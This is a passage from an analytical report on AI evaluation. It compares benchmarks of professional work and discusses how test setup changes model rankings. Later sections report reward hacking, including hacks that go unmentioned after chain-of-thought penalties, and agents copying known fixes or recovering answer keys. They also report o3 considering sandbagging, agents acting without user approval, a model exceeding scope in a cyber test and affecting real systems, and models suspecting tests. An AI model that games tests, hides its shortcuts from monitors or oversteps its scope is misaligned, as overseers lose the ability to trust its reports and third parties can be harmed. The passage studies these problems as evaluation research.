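The zero also depends on how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once models can do them can't measure what share of a job AI can do. The choice of standard matters too, since two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did, but not as well as Epoch AI's staff.

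The October round had only 11 tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Suppose the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The average difference over 11 tasks would then have a 95% interval of about plus or minus 17 points, so a gap of 17 would be barely distinguishable from chance. If the standard deviation were 15, the interval would be plus or minus 10. Fable 5.2's lead is probably real, but 11 tasks are too few to estimate its size to within a few points.

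Hand grading was slow, but using a model instead risked biased grades, because Hong found that the models rated their own output above better work by people. In research tasks, they also reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

### How the index merges benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index compares AI systems that have taken different tests, some much harder than others. Its statistical model gives each system one capability, *c*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *d*, and a steepness, *a*, which is how quickly scores rise with capability. The predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*c* − *d*))). If *a* is 0.1, a system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, one that is 10 points more capable 73%, and one that is 20 points more capable 88%. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses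 by finding the values that best fit all the known scores. Two systems with no benchmark in common can still get comparable capability estimates, as long as other systems have taken the tests that each of them took.

A single score summarizes a system well if systems that do better on one benchmark usually do better on the rest, but it hides any exceptions. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. The overall scores had changed by late October, when Mantell and Stewart gave them as 169 and 166.

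The index also omits whatever its benchmarks omit, and benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade. Hong, Burnham and Bye found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. When Fable 5.1 was given many examples and asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, it included so much information that the chart was hard to read. Two models that differ mainly in judgement could therefore score the same on the index but very differently on Epoch AI's tasks.

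The history of the two models shows signs of this. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on Epoch AI's tasks. Their successors both reached about 173 on the index, up from 166 for Fable and 169 for Astra, but only Fable improved on the tasks, assuming Epoch AI kept the tasks and grading the same. Some users' opinions also fit this pattern. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as excellent at extremely hard problems and poor at working out what the user wanted. He quotes Every, a company of about 30 people that tried the model on its own work and found that nobody on the team loved it.

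But other tests of professional work favour Astra. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks it first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, though it was weak at software engineering. The "alignment" field contributed a lot to its lead. Astra scored 37.6% there, partly because it asked for permission before acting, while Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%. If all 11 fields counted equally, that difference alone would add 2.6 points to Astra's overall lead over Fable 5.2.

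Astra also leads on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports a lead of 5.5 points under partial-credit scoring. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model was used. This difference probably doesn't explain the lead, since Fable would have to average about 75 points higher on the excluded tasks than on the others to close the gap.

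So tests of "real work" can disagree with one another as well as with the index. Epoch AI's tasks are closest to the needs of a small research group that publishes charts and reports. A chip designer might reasonably give more weight to GDPx.

### Near-parity on GDPval, rejection on the Remote Labor Index

Two other measures of paid work disagree far more about how close AI is to professionals. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experts wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, such as preparing a price quote or compiling a report on an insurance claim. Other experts compare a model's finished document with a professional's and pick the better one or call a tie.

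The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. One project was to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of it. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared these two with APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in banking, consulting and law:

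| | APEX-Agents | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 480 | 1,320 | 240 |
| Average time for a person | 2 hours | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Origin of the tasks | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them | Real freelance projects |
| Judge | AI model with a rubric | Human experts | Human experts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 30% | 74% | 4% |

The 74% was the score of GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2025. On these tasks, judges preferred the model's work to the professional's in 60% of comparisons, rated the two equal in 14% and preferred the professional's in the other 26%.

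OpenAI's later results are harder to compare with human work. The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that the company gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported a gain of 6.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments. This gain doesn't show how either model compares with a human expert.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate went from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. On 240 projects, 15.8% is 38 successes (95% interval roughly 12% to 21%) and 2.5% is six (about 1% to 5%). Zvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 has since made another large gain, so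 16.1% is probably no longer the record.

Better testing may account for some of the rise. In the first round, agents had an hour for each project and little of the software they needed. They were later given more software and more time. But Claude Opus 4.5 still scored about 4% after those changes, so most of the increase since then probably came from better models.

### Why the two measures of paid work differ

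The gap between the GDPval and Remote Labor Index results is hard to attribute to scoring, because the two rules are similar once ties count as successes. Under both, the AI succeeds if its work is at least as good as a professional's. Human professionals would not be expected to score 100% under either rule. If two experts were equally good and the judges never called a tie, each would beat the other only half the time. The freelance projects have no human baseline like the 68% acceptance rate that METR found for human code, so it is hard to say how far 16% is from what a second freelancer would achieve.

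Length explains part of the gap. A 29-hour project takes a person about as long as four GDPval tasks. If it were four such tasks in a row, and a model had an independent 74% chance of matching the expert on each, it would match the expert on all four 30% of the time. That is well below 74% but far above the best model's actual score of 4%. APEX-Agents gives another reason to doubt that length explains the whole gap, because its tasks are the shortest of the three and models did much worse on them than on GDPval. Those tasks were deliberately made hard for models, with the useful files hidden among irrelevant ones.

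The kind of work matters more. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and usually produce text or office documents. The freelance projects mostly involve images, video, sound or 3D models, which AI systems handle less well than text. When the index launched, about 46% of failures involved poor-quality work and 36% involved incomplete or malformed deliverables. A model could therefore write reports that experts prefer to a colleague's and still almost never produce an animation that a client would pay for.

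The tools may have caused some of the failures. One of the index's scaffolds runs on Linux, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't work, so agents had to use less capable alternatives. Another scaffold gave agents a separate video model, Veo 3, which is bad at rendering text. A language model could plan a video perfectly and still fail the project because the captions came out garbled. Brand and Burnham suspect such limits made the early scores too low.

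GDPval has weaknesses that could inflate its scores. About 5% of its tasks ask for a forecast or analysis of a period that has since passed, so a model with web access can look up what happened. It is also unclear how much judges considered what an employer would need rather than how the document looked.

Both tests provide all the necessary information at the start and allow no questions or revisions, which is more typical of freelance work than office work. Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores would not mean AI could take over whole jobs. They expect people to spend less time producing work and more time assigning and checking it, much as programmers now do with coding agents.

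### How the setup can change the order

Fable and Astra can swap ranks even when the tasks stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a model's score on each level is (human actions ÷ model's actions)², up to a maximum of 100%. If a person needs 10 actions and the model takes 100, the model scores 1%.

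ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tests models in two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the memory features each company built for its own models. OpenAI's features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

| | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
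|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable leads Astra by 8.7 points in the standard setup and trails it by 2.3 in the adapted one. Astra's lead in the adapted setup is weak evidence that it is better, because both models score close to the maximum there. Comparing Astra's adapted score (100%) with Fable's standard score (79%) would give Astra a 21-point lead that exists in neither setup.

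News outlets made a mistake of this kind with an earlier model. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, from the adapted setup, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the standard one. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, still about eight times Sol's score.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters. The standard software at the time threw away Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

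The setup can even change how much reasoning effort appears to matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's scores at six levels of effort. In the standard setup, they ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. In the adapted setup, they ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the model did almost as well with reasoning turned off.

ARC Prize argues that the standard setup allows a fair comparison across companies and that a truly general system should cope with it. Custom software can also hide a model's weaknesses. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with hand-built software and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This concern applies less to memory settings, which contain nothing about any particular game. OpenAI replies that its settings match how people use its models in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex.

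The standard setup may also have been unfair to some models. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether the setup relied on an older type of connection that lacked features already available for Claude. ARC Prize now publishes both the standard and adapted scores. The adapted score is more relevant to a company that will use Astra through OpenAI's own products, while the standard score is more relevant to one whose software discards the model's reasoning.

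### When the order survives a new test

A new test does not always change a ranking much. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) describes new versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard tests for programs that name the object in a picture. The images were collected and labelled by methods as close as possible to the original ones. All the programs did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but their order stayed almost the same.

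The programs with the highest scores on the original ImageNet test tended to lose the fewest points on the new images. Some researchers had feared that years of using the old images had gradually tuned programs to them, but in that case the newest programs should have lost the most. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. When they chose only the images that human labellers had matched to their labels most consistently, the average score was about 2 points higher than on the original test. The programs' ranking changed very little with the choice of images, even though their scores changed a good deal.

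That result supports trusting rankings under fairly narrow conditions. Recht and colleagues changed the images but kept the task and the scoring rule, and their programs ranged from weak to excellent, so small shifts could not reorder most of them. Epoch AI's study changed the kind of work and compared two models that were already nearly level. Its tasks agreed better with benchmarks when the models differed more. For example, models with downloadable weights trail the best closed models by six to seven months on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, and in the October round they struggled even with the well-defined tasks that the closed models handled best.

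## Shortcuts a model mentions and shortcuts it takes

A model can also earn a high score without solving the problem, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, because training rewards the model for passing the test, however it does so. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often mentions the shortcut. Counting those mentions is an easy way to estimate how often a model cheats. But in one of Google's training runs, the mentions fell by more than half while the cheating probably increased.

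### The Gemini training run

Google described the run when it released Gemini 4 Argon. According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released.

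| Change during training | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Down 61% | How often the model used terms related to hacking |
| Up 26% | Features of its solutions that are associated with hacking |
| From 11.2% to 36.4% | Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention |

The last row is a share of the model's hacks, not of all its attempts. If the model hacked one task in ten at the end of training, it would have hacked silently on 3.6% of tasks. A rising share doesn't prove that silent hacks became more common, because the total number of hacks could have fallen. But silent hacks would have become rarer only if that total fell by more than 69% (1 − 11.2/36.4).

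Suppose the model made 100 hacks at the start. The number at the end depends on how the total changed:

| | All hacks | Mentioned | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 100 | 89 | 11 |
| End, if the total rose by 26% | 126 | 80 | 46 |
| End, if the total stayed the same | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| End, if mentioned hacks fell by 61% | 54 | 35 | 20 |

The last row assumes that the 61% counts openly mentioned hacks. The total would then have nearly halved, which is hard to reconcile with the 26% rise in signs of hacking. The 61% probably counts words instead. If a model used to mention a shortcut five times and now mentions it once, the word count falls but the hack is still openly mentioned. The model may also have stopped using those words on tasks where it considered a shortcut and decided against it.

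Silent hacks increased under all three assumptions, by a factor of about 1.8 to 4.1. The evidence that hacking increased overall is weaker because it depends on the 26% figure, and an honest solution can have features that usually go with hacking.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty also caused the rise in hacking, since ordinary training can teach a model more shortcuts if they earn rewards.

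### Why the penalty changed what the count meant

The number of mentioned hacks equals the number of hacks multiplied by the share the model mentions. As long as that share stays the same, the count rises and falls with the hacking. Penalising mentions pushes the model to mention a smaller share, so the count can fall while hacking rises. In the second row of the table above, mentioned hacks fall by 10% while total hacks rise by 26%, so someone who watched only the mentions would wrongly conclude that hacking had fallen.

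A simple example shows why training might favour silence over honesty. Suppose an honest attempt passes 40% of the time and a shortcut passes 90% of the time. A pass earns 1 point, and mentioning a shortcut costs 0.6. The average rewards are:

- 0.4 for an honest attempt
- 0.3 for a shortcut that the model mentions
- 0.9 for a shortcut that it doesn't mention

Reasoning that leaves out the shortcut gets more reward, so training makes it more common, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

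The result would be different if honest attempts passed as often as shortcuts, because the model would gain nothing by cheating. A penalty can therefore work, particularly if it catches most shortcuts and honest attempts often pass. But a developer can't confirm that the penalty worked by checking only the measure it targets.

A measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. It can arise outside written reasoning too. If a model is penalised when a program finds shortcuts in its finished code, the model could learn to use shortcuts that the program misses. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

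In a policy statement Zvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors, the systems that check a model's reasoning and actions for misconduct. It says it instead uses what the monitors find to make its training tasks harder to exploit. Removing a loophole takes away the reward for the shortcut whether or not the model mentions it. Zvi thinks using monitors this way has probably not damaged monitoring much so far, but suggests that indirect pressure may be one reason reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

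Comparing two models by how often they mention shortcuts is therefore risky. The model with fewer mentions may take fewer shortcuts, or its developer may have trained it in a way that discouraged mentioning them. Evaluators need to know which measures the developer trained on, and they need at least one measure that the developer did not use in training.

### Final scores and the record of a run

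The most detailed evidence about an AI agent is usually its log, which records the agent's instructions, its reasoning, every action it took and how the grader scored the result. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs and reviewed reports from evaluation groups. They found some final scores that were too high, some that were too low, and some that were accurate but didn't reflect dangerous behaviour.

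On SWE-bench, some agents found a later version of the project's code in its stored history and used it to fix the bug. The tests passed, but the score was supposed to measure whether the agent could work out the fix on its own.

A later audit suggests that such copying can account for most of a model's score. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how the company behind the Cursor code editor had an AI model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewer judged that Claude had retrieved a known solution for 63% of its successful fixes. If a model passed 70% of tasks and copied 63% of those fixes, it would have worked out its own fix on only 26% of tasks. The 26% would be a lower limit on its ability, because it might have solved some of the other tasks without finding the answer.

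Attempts to cheat inflate a score only if they succeed. MIRI also describes 18 runs on BrowseComp, a test of web research, in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the answer key. Two attempts succeeded, and only those could have raised its score, but all 18 matter to someone studying the model's conduct.

Kirgis and colleagues' main example of a score that was too low comes from τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. The agent must follow the airline's written policy and make the right changes in a database. The researchers counted a task as solved only if a model succeeded on all five attempts, and the 13 models they examined averaged 20.8%.

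The logs showed faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, so an agent could fail by following the rules. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had errors in the database or the grading. The models averaged 40.0% on the other 25 tasks, so they must have averaged only about 1.6% on the faulty ones.

Part of that increase could come from how the researchers looked for faults. They began with tasks that nearly every model failed, and removing such tasks raises the average even if they are difficult rather than faulty. But they then checked every task by hand, and the faults they describe are specific. An earlier check by a team at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25. The original average was almost certainly too low, but how far depends on which tasks count as faulty.

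### Successful runs that were unsafe

Reading the log can change the verdict on a run even when the score is right. In one case cited by Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities, then answered honestly. Its score didn't show that it had considered this. Other agents, working on websites, broke rules about when they needed the user's input. Such a run can count as a success because it leaves the website in the right state, even though the user never approved the change.

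Models with similar scores can also carry different risks. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 of the sound τ-Bench tasks, in which the simulated customer pressed for something the airline's policy did not allow. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but a difference that large would matter to an airline choosing between the two, and the overall score does not show it.

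A model's actions during a test sometimes cause real harm. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and its actions affected real people and organisations. A score based only on whether the model retrieved the data would not have shown these effects.

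One can reasonably argue that agents should be judged by results alone. If someone needs a bug fixed and a fix already exists, looking it up may be the best thing to do. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark has to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. An agent that succeeds by finding the answer key will not have one when it works on a new bug. A correct outcome can also leave out something the user needs, as when code passes its tests but maintainers would reject it.

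### How much a reader of the logs can miss

People can't read every log, so evaluators increasingly use language models to search them. Kirgis and colleagues tested two models as judges of the airline tasks. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 tasks that the researchers considered faulty, but also flagged 12 of the 25 they considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged nine. These figures may overstate the judges' accuracy, because the researchers made their own decisions after seeing an initial set of automatic labels. Human judgement is also an imperfect standard, since the researchers and the Amazon team disagreed on nine of the 50 tasks.

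Which kind of error matters more depends on the purpose. Someone searching for rare and serious incidents can tolerate many false alarms, because people can check the flagged cases, but a missed incident may never come to light. Someone estimating how often agents cheat needs to keep both kinds of error low. UK AISI treats its counts of detected cheating as lower bounds, because its monitor may miss some cases even after repeated improvements.

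A search can also miss logs altogether. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 logs for cases in which Claude had gained access to real outside systems during tests. The search found three incidents but overlooked a set of logs from models with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million logs and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The wider search makes it less likely that Anthropic missed another serious case, although it still relied on an automatic filter and on Claude's reading of the logs that passed it.

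Google's accidental experiment shows another limit of reading a model's reasoning. If training has made the model less likely to write down its shortcuts, a reader has to infer them from its actions. Monitoring may also be getting harder in general. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misconduct are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

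### When a model suspects a test

Even a complete and accurate log of a test shows only what the model did in that test. The model may also recognize that it might be in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

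The possibility of a test came up in 96% of cases. A model may consider that possibility without believing it, or believe it without behaving any differently, so the figure is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 misbehaves when people use it. But it does make good behaviour in these tests less reassuring, because they contain very little evidence of what the model does when the thought of a test doesn't arise. In a set of 1,000 cases, there would be only 40 of that kind. Even if the model behaved well in all 40, its true rate of misconduct in such cases could still be as high as about 9%.

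To predict conduct in use from a test, an evaluator would need to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work, and how its behaviour changes when it does. Suppose it suspects a test in 96% of test cases but only 10% of real ones. With invented rates of misconduct, the results could be:

| Misconduct when it suspects a test | Misconduct when it doesn't | Rate in the test | Rate in use |
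|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.4% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 1% | 9.6% | 1.9% |

In the second row, the test makes the model look much safer than it is, which is the usual worry about a model that behaves better when it thinks someone is checking. But if the model suspected a test just as often in real use, the two rates would be equal in every row, however much suspicion changed its behaviour. An evaluator can't tell from the 96% figure alone which of these situations applies.

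The third row is possible because a model can also behave worse when it thinks nothing is real. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. They might not have attacked those systems if they had known.

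Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to showing how awareness of a test affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an AI investigator examines signs of the model's internal state, and a judge scores each log from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the signs link that awareness to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of logs, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

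The 43% and the 96% come from different tests and count different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share of cases in which awareness had no effect. We also can't tell from the 43% whether awareness made the model's choices better or worse, or by how much. cheema mainly criticizes Anthropic for publishing little about the direction or size of this effect.

Comparing cases where a model suspects a test with cases where it doesn't would give only a rough answer, because the cases that arouse suspicion may also be the most tempting or the most contrived. A better experiment would present the same situation in more and less realistic versions, and check that the changes altered how often the model suspected a test. If the model behaved the same way across the versions, its behaviour in tests would be better evidence of its behaviour in use, at least in similar situations.

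## Why the methods part: the cases compared

In the eight cases, coarse and detailed results disagreed in different ways and for different reasons:

| Case | Coarse result | Detailed result | Disagreement | Main cause | How far explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains with model size | Sudden jumps under all-or-nothing scoring | Gradual gains under partial credit | Shape of the trend | The score discards information | Well for GPT-3's arithmetic, but some jumps survive smooth scoring |
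| AI-written code | About 58% of issues pass the tests | Maintainers accept about 33%, after correction | Level, perhaps order | The score ignores code quality | Largely, though the size depends on the correction |
| Programmers' speed | Developers estimate 20% less time with AI | Their logs show 19% more | Sign | Developers misjudged their own speed | The error is clear, the reason for it is not |
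| Beginners in biology | About 3.6 times as accurate on computer-based problems | 0.79 times as likely to finish in the laboratory | Level, possibly sign | The test omits laboratory work | Partly, because several explanations remain |
| Judging symptoms | Models alone name a relevant condition 95% of the time | People using them do so under 35% of the time | Level | The test omits the user | Largely for naming conditions, less for choosing care |
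| Emergency triage | Lettered answers rate 17% of emergencies too low | Free answers rate 35% too low | Level, in opposite directions on different cases | The answer format changes behaviour or grading | Poorly, because there were so few emergencies |
| Professional work | Two models roughly tie on an index | One leads by 17 points on Epoch AI's tasks | Order | The index averages over easily graded work | Partly, with only 11 tasks |
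| Shortcuts | Terms related to hacking fall by 61% | Signs of hacking rise by 26% | Sign | Training penalised the measure | Well for the fall, less well for the rise |

The coarse result was more favourable to AI in five of the eight cases: code, programming speed, biology, symptoms and shortcuts. This does not mean that five in eight coarse tests are too generous, because these cases attracted attention for their conflicting results, and people seldom write about coarse and detailed tests that agree.

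### What causes the gaps

Seven causes account for most of the disagreement, and six of them can push a coarse result either way. In this table, "too high" means too favourable to AI:

| Cause | How it made results too high | How it made results too low |
|---|---|---|
| The score discards information | Tests ignore the quality of code | All-or-nothing scoring hides the progress of small models |
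| The average hides differences | Easy work raises a system's overall score | Hard work lowers it |
| The test omits the user or part of the task | Models get a full description that patients would not give | Agents lack tools they would normally have |
| The conditions change behaviour | A model behaves better because it suspects a test | Having to pick a letter stops some models recommending emergency care |
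| Selection distorts the sample | People keen on AI are more likely to answer a survey | Developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most |
| Developers trained on the measure | Models remember published fixes | No clear example |
| Chance | A small sample is lucky | A small sample is unlucky |

Kirgis and colleagues sort such problems differently, by which conclusion fails. A score may not reflect an agent's ability, the ability may not carry over to real use, or an able agent may not be safe. One cause can undermine more than one of these conclusions. For instance, under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that makes a small typing error and one that deletes a whole branch of a project's code both get zero.

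Strict scoring rules have made some leading models look worse than they were. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that made Claude Sonnet 4.5's result about 16% too low on HCAST, METR's set of software tasks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the accepted ranges for numerical answers were too narrow, and Claude Opus 4.5's result was about 17% too low. OpenAI found that overly strict tests also make results too low on coding benchmarks.

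Averages hid large differences in several of the studies. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, ChatGPT Health chose the right letter in about 66% of responses to cases with one right answer, but it did far worse on emergencies than on cases that could wait a few weeks. In Zhang and colleagues' study, chatbots helped overall, but there was a loss of 5 points on the virology design task and a gain of 61 points on one coding task, from 17% to 78%.

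Even the result for a single case can be an average of very different results for different wordings. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) reports that accuracy on its asthma case rose from 74% to 90% without the exam-style instructions. The patient's message was worded in two ways. The whole gain came from the longer wording, where accuracy rose from 48% to 80%, because the models already got the shorter one right every time.

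A test that leaves out the hard part of a job usually makes AI look better. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found a 56% speedup with AI. The programmers had to write a very basic web server and could see the automatic tests it had to pass. Few programming jobs are like that, and the model's training data probably included many similar servers. But leaving out tools makes AI look worse instead. Kirgis and colleagues report that adding missing tools often improves an agent's performance by more than 10%.

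The effect of artificial conditions is harder to predict. Ramaswamy and colleagues thought the artificial conditions in their triage test had made it too easy. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that real patients leave things out and describe their symptoms misleadingly, but a chatbot in real use can ask questions, so the test could either overstate or understate how well the chatbot performs.

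Selection also affected studies other than the two in the table. For its first review of AI-written code, METR chose issues with many human-written tests. Those issues may have been more clearly defined than most, which would favour AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the context, and about 6% overall. If developers mostly withheld work from the contexts with the largest speedups, the overall figure would be too low.

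People can also leave a study without distorting its results much. In the laboratory trial, 25 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, 13 from the chatbot group and 12 from the internet group. Those who left one group may still have differed from those who left the other, but because the numbers were nearly equal, Hong and colleagues' results for those who stayed are less likely to be seriously biased.

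Training on a measure is the only cause whose direction is fairly predictable, since it makes a model look better on that measure. The effect may extend beyond one benchmark. METR points out that developers now often train models with rewards from automatic graders, so models may do better on work that a program can check than on work that needs human judgement. In that case, a new benchmark with an automatic grader could overstate how useful models are even if no model had seen its questions.

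### Which disagreements are contradictions

Two results contradict each other only if they estimate the same quantity and differ by more than chance would explain. The clearest contradiction is in the first programming trial, where the developers' estimates and their logs were both measures of how much AI changed the time the same people needed for the same tasks. At least one had to be wrong, and the evidence favoured the logs.

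None of the seven causes fully explains the developers' mistake. A single overall estimate leaves out what happened on each task, so it could easily be wrong, but that doesn't explain why it was wrong in AI's favour. Participants in the computer-based biology study were often overconfident too, whether or not they used AI. Those who said they were 100% sure of an answer were right about 45% of the time with chatbots and 35% without them.

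In most of the other disagreements, the tests are meant to measure different quantities. Whether a change passes its tests and whether a maintainer would accept it are different questions, so a model's rates on the two can differ without contradiction. Carro and colleagues warn against confusing a criterion, such as correctness, with the metric that evaluators use to measure it. Anyone who treats the two as the same can no longer ask whether the metric measures the criterion well.

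A small sample from METR's early work on code suggests that automatic tests and review disagree mainly because review applies a stricter standard, not because real projects are harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time on METR's own automatically scored tasks that would take a person about an hour. It passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at slightly longer real issues, so the switch to real projects made little difference to its score. But none of the code changes METR reviewed was ready to merge.

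This also removes much of the apparent conflict between benchmark scores and the slowdown in the programming trial. When the trial took place, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, yet developers took longer with AI. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) suggests that the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. A benchmark does not count the time a developer spends bringing a working change up to the project's standard.

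Some differences may be due to chance alone, such as the opposite signs of the laboratory trial's main outcome and its pooled estimate. In the second programming trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones. If AI helped both groups equally, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

The triage case is harder to classify. Lettered and free answers are both meant to measure how often chatbots miss emergencies, but there were too few emergencies to show which format comes closer to the true rate.

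Whether a gap is growing can depend on the scale, as the jumps in model ability sometimes did. In METR's study of maintainers, before any correction, test scores rose 15.5 points a year faster than the acceptance rate (standard error 4.6), a difference that chance would rarely produce. The corrected difference was 9.6 points, which could be due to chance.

Based on the two sets of figures, test scores rose by about 28 percentage points a year and uncorrected acceptance rates by about 12.5. Relative to their averages of 57.6% and 22.7%, those are annual increases of roughly 49% and 55%. The gap therefore widened in percentage points, although the proportional increases were similar. Five models are too few to measure either trend well.

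### How a good proxy can get the sign wrong

Many coarse tests are proxies for an outcome that is slower or more expensive to measure. Medical researchers call these surrogates. Even when a surrogate is closely correlated with the outcome, a change can move the two in opposite directions.

Suppose a company changes its chatbot, and this raises users' test scores by 2 points. Each point of score adds 0.3 to the outcome the company cares about. But the change also does 1 unit of direct harm, in a way that the test does not detect. The total effect is 2 × 0.3 − 1, or −0.4. For three users, the results might be:

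| User | Score before | Outcome before | Score after | Outcome after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3.0 | 12 | 2.6 |
| B | 15 | 4.5 | 17 | 4.1 |
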